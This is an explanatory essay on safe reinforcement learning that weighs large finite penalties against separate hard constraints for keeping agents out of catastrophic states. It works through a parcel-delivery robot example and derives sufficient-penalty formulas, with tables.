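# Catastrophic states in reinforcement learning: large finite penalties or hard constraints

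## Two ways to tell an agent that a state must be avoided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much total reward as it can. The designer writes a rule that scores each outcome, high for good ones and low for bad ones, rather than scripting the agent's behaviour. Programs trained this way play games at expert level, steer drones and run the cooling in data centres.

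Trial and error doesn't suit mistakes that rule out another try, such as a robot falling down a stairwell or a chemical plant exploding. Safe reinforcement learning deals with mistakes of this kind. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reports that the field's literature grew within a few years from tens of publications to more than a thousand.

A designer who wants an agent to avoid a disastrous state can set a penalty for entering it that outweighs anything the agent could gain. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and separately limit how often the agent enters the state, or the probability that it does. The two methods are interchangeable in some problems but not all.

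### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a building and is always in one of two states, working or fallen. While working, it can take a slow route or a fast one. The slow route earns a reward of 0.5 per step with no risk of a fall. The fast route earns 1 per step, but at each step the robot falls with probability q. If it falls, it still collects the 1 for that step, but it breaks and earns nothing afterwards. "Fallen" is an absorbing state, meaning one that the agent never leaves. A catastrophe is entry into an absorbing state that the designer wants avoided above all.

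What happens next depends only on the robot's present state and action. A problem with that property is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as always going slow, or going fast for twenty steps and slow from then on.

To compare policies the designer needs a single score for a whole run. The usual score is the return, the sum of all rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

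return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The robot's discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A value function gives a policy's average return from each state. Under "always slow", the working state has value 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. If the fast route had no danger, always taking it would give the working state a value of 100.

The fallen state has a value of zero, but even if the designer sets no penalty for it, the other rewards unintentionally give the agent a reason to avoid it or seek it. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, trained an agent on a small grid where entering an error state brought no punishment. The agent still had a reason to stay away, because entering the state ended the episode and any chance of reaching the goal. With negative rewards, the incentive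 reverses. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, describe a chain of four states in which every step gives a reward of −1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than the penalty for any other step, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the episode soonest.

### The same problem written twice

Let f equal 1 in the step in which the robot falls and 0 in every other step. Write E for the average over everything chance might do, and Σ for the sum over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The version with a penalty is an ordinary MDP with a changed reward:

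maximise E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − K·fₜ) ]

The version with a constraint keeps the reward as it was and puts f in a second signal, the cost:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ fₜ ] ≤ d

This is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write it as a standard MDP plus the cost and the threshold d in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is feasible if it keeps the cost within the threshold.

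The designer chooses one number in either version, but the numbers are in different units. The penalty K is in units of reward, so choosing it means deciding how many deliveries a fall is worth. The threshold d limits the falls themselves. A designer may find one number much easier to choose than the other, and much of the dispute is about which one is easier.

Penalties come in two conventions, and papers differ. K is a single charge on entry. The alternative is a smaller charge C at every step after the catastrophe, for ever. Counted from the first payment, that stream is worth

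C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a C of 1 therefore does the work of a K of 100. With 0.999 it does the work of 1,000. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, charge C at every step. Nangue Tasse and colleagues charge once and don't discount at all, while Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, charge once and do discount. Anyone who carries a recommended penalty from one paper to another without checking can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. (There is also a small matter of timing. If K falls due in the step of the fall and C only from the next step, the exact conversion is K = γC/(1 − γ), which makes 99 instead of 100.)

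### When expected cost is a probability

The constrained version sums costs without a discount factor, and the robot can fall at most once, so the costs in any single run add up to 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The expected total cost is therefore the probability that the robot ever falls, and d is the highest probability of falling that the constraint permits. A threshold of 0.001 allows one robot in a thousand to fall down the stairs. Geibel and Wysotzki prove the general result. They apply the cost when the process moves from the error state to an extra, empty final state, so the sum is also correct for runs that start in an error state.

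The equality no longer holds with discounting. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that a discounted risk is never larger than the true one and gives most weight to errors in the near future. Massiani and colleagues show that in a deterministic system, a run that fails at time t has a discounted risk of γᵗ, which approaches zero as t increases.

The robot's probability of ever falling can be very different from its expected discounted cost. Suppose q is one in ten thousand and the robot takes the fast route forever. It will eventually fall with probability 1, but its expected discounted cost is q/(1 − γ(1 − q)), or about 0.0099. A designer who set a 1% limit on the discounted cost would therefore approve a policy that is certain to end in a fall. If each step carries a 1% chance that the robot's mission ends for unrelated reasons, 0.0099 is exactly the probability that it falls before then. That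 may be what the designer wants to limit if the robot has a natural retirement date, but it isn't if the robot is meant to run indefinitely.

The equality also requires the catastrophe to be absorbing, or at least to count only once. Many papers instead define the cost as time spent in an unsafe region that the agent can leave. If a robot strays onto a wet patch of floor in one run out of a hundred and stays for 50 steps each time, the probability of ever being there is 0.01, but the expected number of steps there is 0.5. Wachi and colleagues note that a limit on expected steps guarantees the same limit on the probability, because an agent that enters the region spends at least one step there. The converse does not hold. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise treat a limit on cumulative cost and a limit on the probability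 of collision as different problems, although a suitable cost can make one imply the other.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) repairs this exactly by adding one bit of memory to the state, which records whether the agent has already visited the hazard, and counting the cost only on the first visit. An absorbing catastrophe with a cost of 1 on entry doesn't need this bit.

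### What "hard" can mean

People who favour constraints often call them hard, in contrast to a soft penalty. The word covers at least four different promises.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[total cost] ≤ d | Single runs can far exceed d, so long as others stay below it |
| Probability of failure | P(ever failing) ≤ d | Up to a fraction d of runs end in catastrophe |
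| Certainty | P(total cost ≤ d) = 1 | For a catastrophe with cost 1 and d below 1, nothing; but there may be no feasible policy |
| Single actions | The agent executes only actions that a checker has verified as safe | The checker's model of the world may be wrong |

The standard CMDP limits expected cost, which control engineers would not call a hard constraint. Brunke and colleagues sort safety into three levels. The highest requires a constraint to hold at every step, and the middle one requires it to hold with a stated probability. They describe the lowest as merely encouraging safety, and they put limits on expected total cost there, next to penalties. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also class constrained reinforcement learning under soft constraints. One reason is that the limit applies to an average. The survey *Physical AI* (2026)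 notes, in discussing safety budgets, that meeting an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual runs. The other reason is that an agent that learns about danger by experience will usually break the limit during training, whatever its final policy does.

For a catastrophe that can happen only once, part of this disagreement goes away. The expected undiscounted cost is the failure probability, so the CMDP already belongs on the middle level. At a threshold of zero, the first three rows of the table are equivalent. Costs are never negative, so if their average is zero, they are zero with probability one. Massiani and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for discounted risk in deterministic systems, but discounting distorts any threshold above zero.

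A limit of zero can be impossible to meet. The robot can meet it because the slow route has no danger. If the slow route had a fall rate of even one in a billion, no policy would be feasible, since a robot that works forever will eventually fall on either route. Geibel and Wysotzki, who worked on controlling an industrial feed tank with random inflows, assumed that an agent generally cannot avoid error states completely, and they let the designer set how much risk to allow.

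Unlike the other three methods, a ban on single actions takes effect before the agent acts. Krasowski and colleagues describe a safety function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 only if it can verify the pair as safe. The system can then hide unverified actions from the agent (masking), swap an unverified choice for a safe one (replacement), or move it to the nearest safe action (projection). The check may reject harmless actions, but it must never pass a dangerous one. This requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, and the method can't be used without one. The ban offers protection during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes this contrast with penalties, describing a limit on each step as a method that aims to prevent every collision, even while the agent is still learning.

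The check also has to cover states that lead unavoidably to catastrophe. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop, so every available action ends in a collision. A rule that bans only the collision can't prevent it at that point. The states from which an agent can still avoid catastrophe for ever form the viability kernel, and an effective ban has to keep the agent inside it. Penalties have a similar problem, since their effect has to propagate back from the catastrophe to the last moment when the agent could have avoided it.

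### A price on risk

The usual way to solve a CMDP brings the penalty back. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = E[return] − λ · (E[total cost] − d)

Here π is the policy. The agent searches for the policy that maximizes L, while a second process searches for the λ that minimizes it. The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against the policy. It increases when the robot's chance of falling is above d, which makes the bracket positive, and decreases when the chance is below d.

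When λ is fixed, the term λ·d is a constant that the policy cannot change. The remaining terms are the return minus λ times the cost, which is the penalty problem with K equal to λ. Geibel and Wysotzki show this equivalence for their method, in which weighting value against risk has the same effect as a one-time negative reward on entering an error state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the multipliers conversion factors between rewards, and shows that knowing the right factor may not be enough to recover the right policy.

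So once the size of the penalty is fixed, the agent has the same task under both methods. The difference is whether the designer chooses that size and accepts the resulting risk, or chooses how much risk to allow and leaves the size to be found.

The equivalence holds only if reward and cost share a discount factor. If the return is discounted at 0.99 and the cost is undiscounted, they can't be combined into one ordinary reward. The designer then has to choose between a threshold that is a true probability and a problem that standard algorithms can solve. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a compromise in which the agent learns with the discounted risk, but the undiscounted risk determines whether the policy is acceptable.

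### Three positions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues favour the penalty. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, so it is better to improve the reward than to add a second signal and a new objective. They appeal to the reward hypothesis, a conjecture that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Geibel and Wysotzki prefer a constraint. In a chemical plant the return represents the yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to include the harm from an explosion that may kill people. With a large negative reward, the operator also wouldn't know how probable the explosion is.

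A third position ranks policies by their probability of catastrophe and uses reward only to break ties. This differs from a threshold of zero because it still picks a policy when every policy carries some risk. It is also separate from the choice between penalties and constraints. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the rewards, and then look for a penalty that produces it. Geibel and Wysotzki, by contrast, say that minimum risk is generally not what anyone wants.

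The robot example illustrates the questions on which the positions disagree. These include how large K must be when q is tiny and not known exactly, whether a reward with a lower bound can represent a harm without one, whether adjusting λ converges to a policy that stays within the limit, and which method performs better in direct comparisons. The hardest question is how any of these methods can help a robot that has not yet learned which route has the stairwell.

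## The case for a large finite penalty

The case for a penalty begins with the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that a single reward signal can capture any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, works out which requirements a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold. If Sutton is right, some reward function captures the goal "never fall down the stairs", and the designer only has to find the right number for a fall. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further and hypothesises that intelligence itself serves the maximisation of reward, but neither hypothesis specifies how large the penalty should be.

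The second, practical argument is that an MDP with a penalty is still an MDP, so every standard algorithm works on it unchanged. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues chose a penalty for this reason in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They studied software that switches a vehicle between an experimental controller and a trusted backup and must never allow a collision. Penalizing collisions in the reward let them use what they call "off-the-shelf, vanilla" reinforcement learning.

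They also show how the obvious hand-written rules fail. One rule lets the experimental controller run unless its next move would cause a collision. In a three-state example, that controller's first move is harmless but leads to a state where both controllers crash. Looking further ahead doesn't fix the rule, because a crash can become unavoidable more steps in advance than the rule checks. A stricter rule keeps the vehicle among states that the backup can certainly handle, which is safe but can sacrifice reward. In another example, the experimental controller visits a state that the backup couldn't handle and always returns unharmed. On its own it is safe and collects the maximum reward, but the strict rule never permits the trip and collects none. An agent that maximises a penalised return avoids both mistakes if the penalty is large enough, because it takes the whole future into account.

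Engineers have usually found "large enough" by trial and error. The third argument for penalties is that they can calculate it.

### A sufficient penalty, step by step

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty for a world where each action has exactly one outcome. Suppose the delivery robot's fast route now runs down a ramp towards the stairwell. A robot that rolls onto the ramp can't stop or turn back, and it keeps earning rewards until it falls. Thomas and colleagues call states like the ramp irrecoverable. The designer has to list only the states that count as violations, here the bottom of the stairs. The designer doesn't have to identify the irrecoverable states, which would take knowledge of how the world behaves.

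The proof requires failure to come reasonably soon after the fatal action. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between the two. Let every ordinary reward lie between r_min and r_max, and let the agent receive a penalty of C at every step once it has failed. The proof compares the highest return possible for a run that includes a fatal action with the lowest return possible for a run that stays safe.

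On the best doomed run, the agent earns r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever:

best doomed return = [ r_max·(1 − γᴴ) − C·γᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

On the worst safe run, it earns r_min for ever. A safe state always has at least one action that leads to another safe state, so the agent can count on this much:

worst safe return = r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is sufficient if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and solving for C gives

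C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Above this value, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one, so an optimal policy never takes an unsafe action. (Thomas and colleagues start counting at the doomed state rather than at the action that leads there. Strictly, that makes their exponent one step too small.)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives these values:

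| Steps to failure, H | Most the agent can earn before failing | Sufficient C, paid every step | Same penalty as a single charge on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 63 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 99 | 151 | 15,100 |

A small penalty is enough to prevent quick failures. A robot that falls within ten steps loses all its later deliveries, so a penalty of about a tenth of one step's reward, repeated at every step forever after the fall, is enough to keep it off the ramp.

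Slow failures need a much larger charge, mostly to make up for discounting rather than to offset the extra earnings. In the table, the doomed robot's earnings grow about tenfold between H = 10 and H = 500, while the single charge grows more than a thousandfold. A charge applied 500 steps from now counts for only 0.66% of its size when the robot decides, so 15,100 shrinks to about 99, which just cancels what the robot earned before it failed. At this discount factor, each additional 69 steps of delay roughly doubles the required charge.

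A more patient agent needs a smaller penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, a failure 500 steps away requires a C of 0.65, or a single penalty of about 650. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure only 100 steps away requires a C of more than 37,000.

The last term in the formula, −r_max, is easy to overlook. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, each C in the table rises by 1, because failing must now be worse than collecting −1 forever. This is why the penalty in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' four-state chain was too small.

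Thomas and colleagues extend the argument to an agent with an imperfect model of its world. The model predicts a set of possible next states instead of one, and the agent gives each action a pessimistic value based on the worst state in the set. If the true next state always lies in the set and some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. This condition is harder to meet in unfamiliar states, where the set has to be large to be sure of including the true next state. In the algorithm they train, they recompute C from the rewards seen so far. They also average over the predictions, because taking the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore.

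### Other ways to calculate it

A designer who can't estimate H can count states instead. Miller and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system with n states and no negative rewards, it is enough to give every unsafe state a reward of

−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

A fixed policy in such a system follows a single path. If the path goes n steps without reaching an unsafe state, it must have repeated a state, and it then follows the same loop forever. Any failure therefore comes within n steps. Designers can also use the theorem to check whether the task can be done safely, because the best achievable return under the new reward is negative exactly when no safe policy exists.

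A penalty chosen with so little information has to be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a top reward of 1, a system of 100 states needs a penalty of about 273, and one of 1,000 states needs 2.3 million. For their own vehicles, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states with the length of an episode. At their discount factor of 0.995, the penalty for an episode of 400 steps is about 1,500.

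Without discounting, the exponential disappears. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) consider tasks that have a deadline and no noise, such as steering several vehicles into formation without a collision. The agent earns a fixed reward for finishing and loses reward for the fuel or time it uses, and the episode ends at once if it breaks a constraint. Ni and colleagues prove that the penalty for breaking a constraint only has to exceed the reward for finishing, as long as the deductions for fuel or time in a successful run can't add up to more than that reward. The proof also requires that there be no bonus for getting closer to the goal, and without one an agent may wander for a long time before it earns anything. They therefore train the agent on easier versions of the task first, which also shows them how large the deductions can get.

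A penalty can also have a plain meaning. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) give a small penalty for each ordinary step and a multiple of it for each step through a bad region. The multiple sets how long a detour the agent will take to avoid the region. In a deterministic world, a multiple of 100 means a robot will walk up to 100 extra steps to stay off one wet tile. The designer can multiply again for a worse region, and so rank several bad regions with a single number. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can say what a penalty of 15,100 stands for, although it works most naturally when the task is to minimize steps.

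### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

A designer wants the penalised agent to stay safe and to do its task as well as any safe agent could. Miller and colleagues prove that it will do both if rewards are never negative, and Ni and colleagues prove the same for tasks with a deadline. Massiani and colleagues prove it without either restriction for any penalty above a finite threshold, and their proof shows why raising the penalty further changes nothing.

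Massiani and colleagues use the viability kernel in their proof. In the ramp example, the kernel is every part of the building except the ramp and the bottom of the stairs. They assume that an agent outside the kernel will fail within some fixed time T_f whatever it does, and then compare values on the two sides of the kernel's boundary.

Outside the kernel, the agent pays the penalty K no later than T_f steps from now. If R is the highest reward available there, no state outside can be worth more than

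R·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − K·γ^(T_f)

This upper limit falls without end as K grows. Inside the kernel, the best safe policy never fails and so never pays K. Its value is the same whether K is 10 or 10 million. At some finite K, therefore, the best that leaving can offer drops below the worst that staying can offer. Massiani and colleagues call the threshold p*, and for discrete time they give

p* = [ R·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

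R_out is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or is taken outside it. R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside, and V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst starting point in the kernel. The formula has the same form as the one from Thomas and colleagues, including the division by a power of the discount factor. The main difference is that Thomas and colleagues assume a safe agent might earn the lowest reward forever, whereas Massiani and colleagues use V_min, which assumes that the agent acts competently.

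Raising the penalty K beyond p* only lowers the value of states that the optimal agent never visits. The designer therefore doesn't need to know p* exactly, as long as K exceeds it. Overestimating T_f or the rewards outside the kernel makes K larger but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The size of the penalty would have to be accurate if the agent were trading deliveries against falls.

The result also shows that when the world is deterministic and no risk is permitted, a penalty above p* and a hard constraint yield the same policies, so the choice between them is only a matter of convenience. Deleting every state outside the viability kernel, along with every action that leads out of it, leaves an ordinary MDP with rewards and no cost signal. Its optimal policies are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem with a threshold of zero. That problem therefore has an optimal policy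 that involves no randomness and doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Constrained problems that permit some risk generally have no such policy, and Massiani and colleagues concede that a penalty is a poor tool for them.

A penalty is more convenient than deleting states and actions. To delete the right ones, a designer must know the kernel in advance, and kernels are hard to compute. The designer can solve the penalised problem without knowing the kernel, and the solution can reveal it. If the designer removes all task rewards and keeps any positive penalty, the resulting value function is zero inside the kernel and negative outside.

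All this assumes that the agent has a safe option. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a limit on worst-case cost, states this condition explicitly. The method applies a penalty of −n for exceeding the cost limit. If the best policy's value stays finite as n grows without bound, that policy must have zero probability of entering the penalised region, since any positive probability multiplied by an infinite penalty would be infinite. The argument would hold even if outcomes were random. But if every policy carries some risk, every policy is worth minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. To ensure that acceptable answers exist, the paper sets the cost limit from the costs of correct answers that an imitation-trained model has already produced.

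### Rewards that pay on the way to failure

Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest sufficient penalty for a simplified satellite. The state is the satellite's distance from a planet and its speed towards or away from it, and a small thruster can push the satellite in either direction. The goal is to hold the satellite at a distance of 10 units, where the forces on it balance. The satellite fails if it comes within 1 unit of the planet and crashes, or drifts beyond 15 units and loses radio contact. They divided the states into a grid of 401 by 301 points and solved the problem exactly with a discount factor of 0.6.

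With a reward of 1 at the balance point and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough, because a satellite on its way to a crash never collects the reward.

Designers rarely use a reward this sparse, because an agent can search for a long time before finding it. One natural replacement gives a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is within 1 unit of the right distance, at any speed. The required penalty then jumped to 111, because a satellite can cross that band too fast for its thruster to stop it and still collect the reward before it is lost. Another replacement subtracts 1 for high speed and a little for using the thruster. The required penalty rose to 136, because this reward punishes safe satellites that need to manoeuvre, even though it never rewards doomed ones.

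These numbers are large for the problem. At a discount factor of 0.6, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth only 2.5. The reason is again delay, since a penalty of 111 that arrives in eight steps counts for about 1.9 now. But only the task reward changed between the three versions, which shared the same dynamics and discount factor. A designer who needs an enormous penalty should check whether the ordinary rewards are positive in states the agent can't come back from, or negative when it stays where it is safe. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise p*, and they can lower it.

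Massiani and colleagues work out a second example by hand, in which a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time while it drives and gains 1 per unit while it falls. With moderate discounting of future rewards, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 if it takes five. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. Penalising the robot as it crosses the edge avoids the delay, but requires knowing where the edge is.

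Greater patience helps only up to a point here. The robot loses 5 in total by driving to the far end of the shelf, where the charges stop, and gains 1 by falling. As its patience increases, the threshold therefore rises from 4.4 and levels off near 6.

### What the proofs assume

The main results assume deterministic dynamics, so how large a penalty must be when outcomes are uncertain is a separate question. Where chance can make an agent fail whatever it does, Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk instead of a penalty, which they expect to harm performance.

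Massiani and colleagues also assume a bounded time to failure. This assumption fails in many smooth mathematical models, where states just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, so T_f is infinite and the formula gives no finite penalty. A common model of walking robots, for example, contains states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are wrong on this point, because real robots that can avoid a fall can usually stop within two steps. They compare a model of landing honeybees in which the bee slows down forever and never touches the surface, whereas real bees do land because their legs reach it first. This reply is plausible for falls and collisions, but weaker for slow damage such as corrosion or a gradual build-up of debt, where the real delay can be long.

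Some finite penalties can produce the same policy as a hard constraint, but only if the policy is optimised exactly, which is the assumption that practice breaks most often. Suppose a policy can gain g units of reward for each unit of risk x it accepts. If the penalty is proportional to risk, the policy nets gx − Kx, and its best choice is to take no risk once K exceeds g. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the risk, the policy nets gx − Kx², and its best choice is x = g/(2K), which is above zero however large K is. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that smooth penalties usually match the constraint only as their size goes to infinity, and that only certain penalties with a sharp corner can match it at a finite size. A fixed penalty for failing has such a corner because its expected size is proportional to risk, and risk can't go below zero.

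Many popular algorithms keep the agent exploring by adding a bonus for randomness, which is measured as entropy. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, extend the earlier theorem to this case and find that no finite penalty is exact. However, a large enough penalty makes the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the policy's most likely action is always safe.

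If a fatal action's value is lower than a safe one's by ten times the temperature, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to choose it. A robot that faces that choice a million times will still almost certainly fall. The remedy is to always take the most likely action after training. The penalty must also grow with the temperature, since the same gap in value deters the agent less at higher temperatures. On a small grid with a cliff, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

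The bonus also helps because it rewards the agent for keeping its options open, so the agent stays further from the edge of a cliff, where fewer actions are safe. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances to their actions, although some of the hopping robots did so by standing still.

The proof may not hold for neural networks, because it needs values inside the kernel to be independent of values outside it. A network that learns a value of −15,000 for the ramp may also lower its estimate for the safe corridor beside it. In 2021, Massiani and colleagues left open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such agents. They advise using the smallest sufficient penalty, even though a larger one is harmless in theory. *CSPO* and Ni and colleagues likewise warn that oversized penalties make training unstable,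 and *CSPO* adds that they can make the agent too cautious.

The experiments of Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference between what the theorem guarantees and what training produces. Their switching software never caused a collision in the reported tests, and it often used the experimental controller over 50% more than the standard methods did. But they relied on testing as well as the calculated penalty, evaluating the network after each of 20 rounds of training, discarding the unsafe versions and keeping the best of the rest. In two of the five scenarios, a standard method used the experimental controller more, so the network's policy there was safe but not optimal.

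Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the penalty while keeping a single value function. They cap the value of each action at a second quantity, which measures how close the current policy will come to failure. Once this safety value is the lower of the two, additional reward does not raise the action's value. The method allows for an adversary that disturbs the system after seeing the agent's action. Rao and colleagues prove that the policy stays safe at all times once learning has converged, and report almost no violations in simulated control tasks. But the value is no longer a plain sum of rewards, so standard algorithms need changes, and the agent has to learn the two quantities at different speeds. The designer must also scale the distance from failure to be comparable with the task's return, and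 so still has to choose how to measure safety in units of reward.

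## The case for a separate safety constraint

A designer who sets a penalty has to decide how bad a catastrophe is in units of reward. Supporters of constraints argue that designers rarely know that number but often know how much risk they can accept. They also argue, on mathematical grounds, that for many limits on risk, no penalty reliably produces the right behaviour.

### Choosing a limit instead of a price

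Suppose a hospital will accept at most one fall per hundred missions from its delivery robots. It can set the constraint's limit to d = 0.01 without knowing anything about the reward. To get the same result with a penalty, the hospital would have to know how much reward the robots gain by taking risks, which depends on the building, the robots and the scale of the reward.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) applies this argument to deep learning as a whole, where engineers often enforce a requirement by adding it to the training objective with a fixed weight. The weight has no meaning by itself, because it only sets the importance of one quantity relative to others that may be in different units. Its effect is hard to predict, and a weight that works for one network or task may fail on another. A constraint uses a threshold in the same units as the requirement, so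 the threshold carries over more easily to other networks and tasks.

Two small experiments illustrate how hard it can be to guess the weight. In the first, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in one. In the second, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the constrained method. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that works. Neither experiment involves an agent or a catastrophe, so together they show little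 more than that weights can be hard to guess.

A limit also doesn't have to be reset when the task changes. If the hospital decides that deliveries are worth twice as much and doubles every reward, it has to double the penalty too, or the robots will become less careful. The limit of one fall in a hundred can stay the same. Subtler changes to the rewards can also require a new penalty, because the penalty threshold that Massiani and colleagues derive depends on the reward function.

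In a reply to *Reward is enough* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add that an agent trained on one merged reward has to learn a new policy whenever the designer changes the mix of objectives. An agent that learns about each objective separately can recombine what it has learned. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) trains a policy that takes the cost limit as an input, so the designer can tighten or relax the limit after training.

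Ramirez and colleagues consider accountability a more fundamental reason for a separate constraint than convenience. A stated limit is either true or false of the finished system, so outsiders can check it, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. However, checking a very low limit takes many test runs. Even if no run fails, it takes about 300 to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a hundred, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

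They also answer several objections. One is that fixed weights are simple and often good enough. They reply that "good enough" doesn't describe a requirement that nobody may break. Another is that constrained problems can be hard to solve, which they take as a reason to develop better methods. A third is that a system that meets its limit on the training data may exceed it in use. They reply, correctly, that penalties have the same weakness, but it still makes a stated limit less valuable, because the people affected by the system care about the failure rate in use.

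### A choice that no price can settle

Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.1. The safe action gives a reward of 0 and never causes a catastrophe. The designer permits a probability of catastrophe of at most 0.01.

Let x be the probability that the agent takes the risky action. Its average reward is x, and its probability of failure is 0.1x. The limit requires 0.1x ≤ 0.01, so x can be at most 0.1. Average reward increases with x, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. It earns 0.1 on average and fails 1% of the time.

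Now suppose the designer uses a penalty K instead. The agent's average score is

x − K·(0.1x) = x(1 − 0.1K)

and its best choice depends only on the sign of the bracket:

| Penalty K | Best choice of x | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 (always gamble) | 0.1 |
| Exactly 10 | Any value, since all score 0 | Anything from 0 to 0.1 |
| Above 10 | 0 (never gamble) | 0 |

No penalty makes x = 0.1 the only optimum, and neither would a more elaborate reward. Any reward gives the risky action some average value a and the safe action some average value b, so a policy that takes the risky action with probability x scores xa + (1 − x)b. This score is linear in x, so it is either highest at x = 0 or x = 1, or the same for every x.

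The general result goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may not. The example here uses the same numbers as one by Massiani and colleagues. In their example, the risky action always leads to failure one step later, and a discount factor of 0.1 replaces the probability.

Csaba Szepesvári's 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits Altman and gives an example with another odd feature: the right behaviour in a state depends on how often the agent starts there, which is never true in an ordinary MDP. The agent starts on the left or on the right. Moving from left to right earns 1 in reward but −1 on a second signal, whose average must not fall below zero. Starting on the right earns 1 on both, and staying on the left earns nothing on either. If the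 agent starts on the left half the time, it should always move. If it starts there three-quarters of the time, it should stay put in two-thirds of those cases. The randomness needed is limited, since with a single constraint some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

In the one-choice example, if the designer permits no risk, any penalty above 10 gives the right policy. This is in line with the equivalence that Massiani and colleagues proved for deterministic systems. If the designer permits a failure probability of 0.1 or more, the limit has no effect and the agent needs no penalty. The difficulty with penalties arises at every limit above 0 and below 0.1.

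This also narrows Ramirez and colleagues' mathematical objection. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which a system exceeds its limit. When the limit is zero, every catastrophe exceeds it, so a penalty for each catastrophe is exempt too. Their objection therefore applies only when the designer permits some risk.

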